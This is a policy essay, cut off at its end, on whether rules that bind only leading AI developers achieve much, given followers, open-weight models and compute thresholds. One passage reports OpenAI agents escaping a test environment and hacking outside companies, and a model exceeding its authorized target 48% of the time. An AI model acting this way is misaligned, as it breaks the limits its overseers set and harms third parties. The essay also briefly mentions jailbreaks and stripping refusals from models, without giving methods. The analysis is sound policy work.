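# Regulating only the leading AI developers when followers, open-weight models and foreign firms are not bound

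## The objection and the claims it rests on

Most government rules for the most advanced AI apply to a handful of companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require "frontier" developers, those building the most advanced models, to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The *responsible scaling policy v3* of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lists all three. Legislators usually identify these developers by their revenue or the computing power they use for training. A leader-only rule is one that binds, in law or in practice, only the few most advanced or largest developers.

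The usual objection to rules that bind only the leading developers is that someone else will build the same thing a little later and less carefully. People raise it against rules with very different aims, and some draw much stronger conclusions from it than others.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The AI models these rules address are very large sets of numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer runs data through it, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The first phase, pre-training, uses mostly text from the internet. Post-training then uses specialized data and practice tasks to shape the model for particular work. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to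 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Some laws impose duties above a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia Rubin R200 chip performs 35 quadrillion operations a second in dense workloads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At full speed, one chip would take about 90 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand would take a little over three days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

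Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor them and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights publicly, and anyone can download and modify them, as Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Smaller open-weight models run on a personal device, but the largest are harder to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has roughly three trillion weights, and a model of that size needs very powerful hardware, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

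Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer uses to prevent harmful use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply through a verification program. Many safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply when someone runs downloaded weights elsewhere. For this reason, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights.

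### The developers in late 2026

A leader is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta meet this definition. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, the highest of any public model, on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The ranking varies by test. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

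A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after a leader has shown it, and a fast follower does so within months. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) uses "fast followers" for Chinese AI companies in general. The main ones are Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, scored 47. The lag is the time between a leader reaching a capability level and a follower or open-weight model matching it, and recent estimates mostly fall between three and nine months. Those estimates describe followers that can learn from a leader that is still advancing. Catch-up time is a separate measure of how long a follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped.

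Many followers also publish their weights. In early November, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public model repository, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But being behind, publishing weights and being Chinese do not always go together. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service. Thinking Machines, an American firm well behind the leaders, publishes weights, and Google, a leader, released its open Gemma 4 models in April. The American leaders keep even their older flagship models closed, partly because they fear distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

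Finally, a foreign developer is one that works under a different government from the one that wrote the rule, though it may still be regulated. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export control list and required exporters to register in the meantime. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* says China already has an extensive framework for AI risks.

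### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. The rule binds only leaders.
2. Developers outside the rule reach the same capability after a short lag.
3. Those developers are less careful.
4. How much harm occurs, or how fast AI advances, depends on the least careful developer that has the capability.

So the rule achieves little.

Each premise is less precise than it looks. For example, the claim that a rule covers only the leading developers can mean that its text exempts smaller ones, or that it covers everyone on paper but can't be enforced against a company abroad or control weights that others have already copied. The narrowest case is a company's own safety policy, which binds only that company.

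Whether a follower has "the same capability" also depends on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests independent work in a computer's command line, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of the original GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot ran those tests itself, and nobody else had checked the results when news.at reported them. The 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index suggests a very different distance. Which comparison matters depends on the rule's purpose. For a rule meant to stop AI-assisted break-ins, the relevant lag is in hacking skill, not in drafting spreadsheets.

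A developer can take some kinds of care without taking others. It can train a model to refuse harmful requests, test it for dangerous skills, watch how people use it, and be willing to hold it back. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more weights, says independent testers found Chinese open models far easier to jailbreak (that is, to talk out of their restrictions) than American ones. Moonshot, however, says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That is the company's own account, but it describes an attempt at a safeguard that stays with the model after it is downloaded. Even a conscientious publisher may have no way to watch users, and Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of these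 models as a limit on any safeguard that the developer has to operate.

The leaders' own caution also varies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. OpenAI then built a test for that kind of overreach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and that Astra never did. The premise requires only that followers are worse than leaders, but how much worse they are affects the rest of the argument.

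The objection rests mainly on the claim that risk depends on the least careful developer. This fits deliberate misuse well, since an attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another. Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability at time *t*, and a developer outside the rule offers it without safeguards after a lag *L*. A perfect rule on the leader then delays the earliest possible misuse from *t* to *t* + *L*. Other harms add up across developers. If accidents rise with use, for instance, a rule on the companies with the most users prevents a large part of the total whatever the followers do, and the least careful developer adds only the accidents from its own models.

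The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. If true, they imply that the rule gains a period of length *L*, but calling that period "little" requires a further judgment about what people could do with the time.

### Only delay, no effect, or a worse outcome

The mildest conclusion is that a leader-only rule merely delays harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that slowdowns have a similar limit. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He still thinks slowing down within that limit is worthwhile, and he wants to protect the lead to allow more time. Others conclude from the same limit that a leader-only rule would be useful for only a few months.

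A stronger conclusion is that the rule is useless. That would follow if a model with the dangerous capability were already public before the rule took effect, since restricting the leaders would then not keep the capability from anyone. Khawam defends a narrow version of this view, that rules aimed at a developer's control come too late once the weights are out, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) records a broader version, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts heard from people around her. It holds that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". A few years is a long delay by the standards of this field, so the speaker has gone from saying that slowing AI only delays the outcome to saying that it is useless. Grace suspected that such reasoning comes from a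 bad mental habit of treating a regulation as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project, and a finite delay as no time at all.

The objection's strongest conclusion is that the rule makes matters worse by shrinking the lead of the careful companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written at length about when slowing AI would help, warned in 2023 that a slowdown would probably do net harm if it was not global, ended too early, was easy to evade, or fell mainly on cautious developers or even just on the leading ones. More companies would then compete at the frontier, and the less cautious would gain ground. Developers could also scale up training very fast once the restraint ended.

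He judged proposals by their timing and by which developers they covered, and did not oppose regulation in general. He would have welcomed the leaders slowing down together shortly before AI became dangerous, when a lead does the most for safety, but thought that doing so too early would use up the lead. He thought strong American regulation would be good unless developers outside its reach eventually came to drive progress. The followers he had in mind at the time included Meta and Inflection, both American, so the argument applies even without foreign rivals. It assumes that the leaders are the careful ones, which he believed was true in 2023 and attributed to luck.

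Anthropic has since acted on similar reasoning. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the change to a collective action problem. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one company paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, and it concedes that the situation has not yet arisen.

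Some people who accept this reasoning object to a leader-only rule because they want other developers to be bound too. Anthropic's policy recommends outside governance of all relevant frontier developers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the American government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

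Grace is the best-known critic of the assumption that AI development is a race, on which the strongest conclusion rests. She reports the essayist Scott Alexander's worry that pressure for caution will mostly discourage the careful companies and let the reckless ones get there first. She replies that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race, and in some of her simple models the best move is to match a rival's restraint. Writing in TIME the following year, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than someone else would. She argued that AI differs from an arms race, which one of the competitors can win, because the winner may be the AI itself.

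### Rules against a harm and rules against speed

Grace also distinguishes slowing AI progress in general from halting particular kinds of work until they are safe, and the objection depends on the kind of rule. A duty to keep a model from helping amateurs make a biological weapon leaves the leader free to go on improving its models, so it need not shrink the lead much. The claim that such a duty makes matters worse is therefore weak unless compliance is very expensive. The serious objection is that someone who wants to make a weapon can wait a few months and download another model. Its force depends on how long it takes for the first model with the skill but not the safeguards to become available.

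A cap on training compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, is meant to slow development itself, so the fear of losing the lead applies in full. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes such restrictions from a rule that lets companies keep building but makes them hold new models back longer for safety tests. Holding models back does not slow the growth of capabilities, and it leaves followers with less to copy. ChinaTalk expects the United States to keep its lead more easily than most people assume under either kind of rule. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar view for a different reason. He argues that America's real edge is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a few months of research matter less.

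Those who worry about losing the lead also have to say how large a lead would be enough. Qian put that question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

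## How rules select the developers they bind

Whether a rule binds only the leading developers depends on its trigger, the test for who must comply. Current triggers are based on the computing power used to train a model, the revenue of the company that trained it, or only whether a company has signed on to the rule.

The choice of trigger reflects a disagreement about what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on defining the term, point out that a lawmaker might mean the models that go beyond anything AI has done before. That group changes as the field advances, and followers never belong to it. A lawmaker might instead mean every model above some level of danger, which would include followers' models once they catch up. Toner and Fist preferred the first definition because they thought governments most needed to see what was new. However, it is more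 open to the objection that followers are not bound, since it always excludes them.

### Four laws and a pledge

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. In deciding, the Commission considers criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. The Act has no revenue test, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk.

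California's SB 53 selects developers by training compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must write and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

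The California legislature knowingly left followers out of SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. Under SB 53, a developer assessing catastrophic risk may disregard information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A leader therefore cannot discount a danger because a rival's model already gives the same answers.

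New York's RAISE Act originally used compute to decide which developers were large. An amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register. Its fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so a developer with little revenue has some of the same duties but does not face those fines. Companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*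 (2026) explains, so a New York cloud company that rents out a Chinese open-weight model has none of these duties.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes its thresholds as materially identical to those of the other two states. Illinois adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent party each year to check its compliance, and must publish a redacted copy of the report (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

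The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, binds only the companies that chose to sign, and only morally. It has no numerical trigger. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They committed their companies to internal controls on what their models can do, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, according to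 Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text allows that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Providers of any size that offer such a model in the EU |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: risk framework and assessments | The largest American developers, with lighter duties for any low-revenue developer above the compute line |
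| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers register | The same group, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same group, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois |
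| White House Accord | Signature | Internal controls, internal checks, outside evaluator, board committee; all voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers of open-weight models often publish enough for an outsider to estimate which side of a line they fall on. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

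Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training takes about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the number of operations.

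DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and 3% of the American states' threshold.

Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the company. Those figures imply about 6.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations of training compute, which is about twice DeepSeek-V3's total but still below both regulatory thresholds.

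However, the formula covers only pre-training. The three state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. If Zhipu used a little under half as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, GLM-5 would cross the EU's threshold of 10^25. This is plausible, since SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would be using several times more compute for post-training than for pre-training by late 2026. The estimate for GLM-5 is therefore a minimum, and outsiders can't tell how close the true figure is to the threshold.

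Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly three trillion weights, is probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute. If it trained on as many tokens as GLM-5, it would cross that threshold by using more than about 58 billion weights per token, or 2% of its total, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%. To reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 in pre-training on the same amount of text, Kimi would have to use almost a fifth of its weights for every token, which would be unusual for a model of this design. So the EU's presumption probably covers the best Chinese open-weight model, while the state laws probably don't, even though it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's own run of Terminal-Bench.

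### What training compute leaves out

A compute threshold uses the amount of compute used in training as a proxy for what a model can do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that this proxy becomes less reliable over time because every developer wants to cut its compute costs. He cited an open model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. A compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute.

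A developer can also move computation from training to use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it had longer to "think", and the computation used for thinking doesn't count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP, yet beat many frontier models at coding. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

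Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean the compute spent before reinforcement learning and other post-training, so they conclude that a threshold would not capture progress made through those methods. This part of their criticism does not apply to the California, New York and Illinois laws, which count post-training compute. None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses after release.

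Distillation creates another gap, because the definition in SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data should count, and the same question arises for a training run that fails and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, and a company near the threshold would have an incentive to favor the most lenient reading. Toner and Fist compare this to the US rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

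Later modification matters most for open-weight models. SB 53 adds a developer's own fine-tuning to the total for the original training run, but a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who downloads a very large model and spends a few thousand dollars removing its refusals does not meet that threshold, however capable the resulting model is. The EU can treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the original model's training compute, which is far more than removing refusals takes.

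### How many models cross each line

A fixed threshold may catch few developers when it takes effect and many more later. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how fast this would happen. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, set aside a share of it for training models that developers release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

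In April 2025, outside estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the EU's line, and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning expected 165 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). These medians are probably too low because the data include only notable models. Some models above these lines will not come under the law, however, because their developers release them only in other countries. There may also be fewer developers than models, since one developer may release several a year.

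It is hard to judge how well the forecast is holding up in 2026 because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of all AI computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. That looks reasonable for the leaders, based on SemiAnalysis's newer figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, if post-training counts, though some of that work goes into experiments that never become products. If post-training doesn't count, the forecast is far too high. GLM-5 suggests that at least one of the main Chinese developers had not clearly passed 10^25 at the start of the year, so the early growth in the count probably came mostly from leaders.

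That may not last. The computation used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. A developer that started from GLM-5's 6.8 × 10^24 operations and kept up that pace would pass 10^26 in a little under two years. California's threshold, if unchanged, would therefore begin to cover followers around the end of 2027, provided they could get the chips.

California may change its threshold. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that "frontier developer" applies to developers who are "themselves at the frontier". If the legislature follows such advice, the threshold will rise as the leaders advance, and followers will stay exempt even when their models match those that once justified the rule. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold of this kind, set at a tenth of the largest training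 run so far, would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a regulator with a small staff, but it would also permanently limit the rule to the leaders. The EU AI Office can raise or lower its own threshold.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. But they would use a threshold only as an initial filter that triggers notification and further testing. The test results would then help decide what safeguards a developer needs.

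A compute threshold has the advantage that it can impose duties before a model exists. SB 53 applies to a developer that has begun a training run and intends to pass 10^26 operations, whereas a benchmark score requires a model to test. A compute threshold also excludes small companies without a written exemption, because runs of this size cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars when Toner and Fist wrote, which small companies could not afford.

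Ball thought a compute threshold would work badly whether or not regulators kept raising it. If they raised it to match the frontier, it would cover only the largest domestic companies, and smaller ones would soon reach the same capability with less compute. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry, at great cost and with little evidence of harm to justify it. He also said that the largest companies already took safety seriously, so a rule for them alone would add little.

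His reassurance about the largest companies no longer holds up well, at least for OpenAI, whose agents carried out break-ins in July 2026. The worry about covering too much of the industry is also weaker if the threshold is only a filter. A company that crosses it with a harmless model has to file paperwork and perhaps run tests. New York and Illinois also require fees and registration, and Illinois requires an audit, but only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

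Ball's point about smaller companies is much harder to answer, because a compute filter does nothing about a model that falls below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's argument works best for the first appearance of a dangerous capability. Toner and Fist expected new capabilities to appear first in the models trained with the most computation, and as long as that holds, a threshold lets the government learn of them early. It is much less useful for finding a model that does the same thing a year later with less computation. A state can reasonably use compute to get warning of new dangers, but to keep a known capability out of the wrong hands it needs some other way of finding the models that have it.

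### Choosing companies instead of models

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating companies. A law could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the sum only as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could combine it with a compute test.

The reasons given for regulating companies rather than models are mostly practical. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so the trigger needs less updating, and nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company-wide rule can also address dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as a developer guarding a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it. Requiring leaders to protect their secrets can therefore slow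 down followers that the rule doesn't bind.

A developer might try to escape the rules by dividing its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. The state laws guard against similar splits by counting affiliates' revenue.

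Spending is a better test than revenue for a well-funded company that has no product. Safe Superintelligence, the American laboratory led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Under the state laws, a company like this would have only the lighter duties even if it trained the most capable model in the world. A $1 billion spending test would cover it once it spent fast enough.

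Neither a revenue test nor a research-spending test reliably covers foreign followers, as critics of leader-only rules would want. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, so a revenue test would not exclude it, but whether the state laws' heavier duties apply also depends on its training compute and on whether it operates in the state. Zhipu, a smaller specialist, reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan (some $43 million) and research spending of roughly $300 million. Its revenue would have to grow more than elevenfold to reach the states' threshold, and its research spending more than threefold to reach $1 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Lawmakers could lower the spending threshold to $200 million to cover companies like Zhipu, but that would also cover many American start-ups that the higher threshold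 is meant to spare.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think it would still be necessary. If only a manageable number of followers had the capabilities, a separate law could cover those companies, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They "do not have any very good answer" to the wider problem. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they have more confidence in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

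The Commission's power to designate is the only trigger in force that can pick out a small company's cheap model on the basis of its capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of capability-based triggers because developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings new duties. This problem is serious for closed models, where regulators depend heavily on the developer's own tests, but less so for open-weight models, which regulators can download and test themselves.

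## How capabilities reach followers and how long it takes

A small company's model can match an older and far more expensive one because training costs keep falling. In 2017, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how such savings affect the gap between developers with large and small budgets. The savings can help followers reproduce old capabilities and leaders reach new ones.

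### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer invests *i* dollars, which buys *b* operations of training compute, and the training produces a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h depends on hardware prices and f_a on the quality of the developer's algorithms. Combining them gives p = f_c(i), the performance p that an investment i buys. Performance is a direct measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. It rises smoothly, but a capability such as writing working code can appear quite suddenly once performance passes a certain level.

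Hardware and algorithms both improve, so f_c rises over time. Each year, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with three developers and a "Capability X" that none of them can reach at first. An efficiency gain lets the largest investor reach X. The other two developers' models also improve, but not enough to reach it. After another gain, a company with a moderate budget reaches X, and after a third, so does an individual. By then the largest investor is well beyond X and may have found a further capability that nobody else has.

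The developer that spends the most always has the best AI system because of two assumptions in the model: every developer faces the same f_c, and more money always buys more performance.

The same reasoning gives a rough lag if performance depends only on investment multiplied by efficiency. Suppose the leader spends *k* times as much as the follower, and efficiency grows by a factor of *G* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, where

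L = log k / log G

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months. These rates make *G* about 3.6, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 22 months behind. If both budgets grow enough to increase each developer's training compute about 4.5-fold a year, as has happened at the frontier, and algorithms improve at the same rate, *G* is about 11 and the lag falls to about 11 months. Most recent measurements of the lag are shorter still. Either language models are becoming cheaper to train much faster than image classifiers did, or followers are getting help from something other than general progress.

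### When leaders lose their advantage

Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which spending more does not improve performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Once leaders reach a ceiling, falling costs help only the developers behind them, who gradually catch up. The ceiling may also be practical. A voice-control system that needs to recognize 20 commands does not become more useful when its model learns rare words. The same could be true of some harmful uses, where an attacker only needs a model that is good enough.

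Developers don't have equal access to efficiency gains. Leaders can hire more researchers and keep their discoveries secret, and some design their own chips. They may also use their best models to speed up their research. These advantages lengthen the lag between leaders and followers. But a follower with unusually good engineers can build a capable model with fewer resources, as DeepSeek did.

Some dangerous capabilities may also need very little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Pilz and his co-authors expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they think specialized biological models could be an exception. A leading developer would not necessarily be the first to build such a model, and regulators would get no warning from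 a compute threshold.

### Published methods and cheaper training

Leaders used to publish much of what followers needed. In 2019, OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but it disclosed almost none of this when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy slows imitation, but followers can still see that an approach works. Four months after OpenAI's o1 showed the value of longer reasoning, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. It rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI.

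There is no settled figure for how quickly the compute needed to train a language model to a given capability is falling. A rough comparison is possible using Epoch AI's (2026) estimates of training compute and its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3, released some 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10^24 and scored 133. To explain the difference in compute, requirements would have had to halve about every eight months, or somewhat faster because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher.

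A more recent pair of models gives a far higher rate. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. If compute requirements had halved every nine months, Kimi would have needed only about a third less compute than GPT-5. Epoch marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Even so, general progress in algorithms is unlikely to explain an elevenfold reduction in half a year. Moonshot may have been unusually efficient, OpenAI may have used much of its compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure, or Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

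A follower does not always need to train a new model from scratch. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company attributes every improvement to post-training on the same base model. If so, a follower can gain a good deal of hacking skill without paying for another large pre-training run.

### Chips, staff and theft

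Cheaper hardware eventually brings capabilities to people with no research budget. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Users don't need to train anything if somebody has published such a model.

Training frontier models still takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and followers have far fewer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while Parrack estimated about nine times. By the formula above, gaps of that size would mean lags of about 11 to 14 months, if national totals were a fair guide to how much computing power individual developers can use. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had to postpone releases as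 the United States tightened its rules on such rentals. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips so that it needs fewer foreign ones.

Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought this was the main way efficiency improvements still spread, because the leading companies had stopped publishing them. Followers also have plenty of people who can work out a method themselves. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours.

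Theft can shorten the lag much more abruptly. A spy who steals a training method saves the follower some research, but the follower still needs the chips to use it. Stolen weights give the thief the finished model, so the lag for that model lasts only until the theft. Competitors, governments and well-organized terrorist groups might attempt this.

### Distillation

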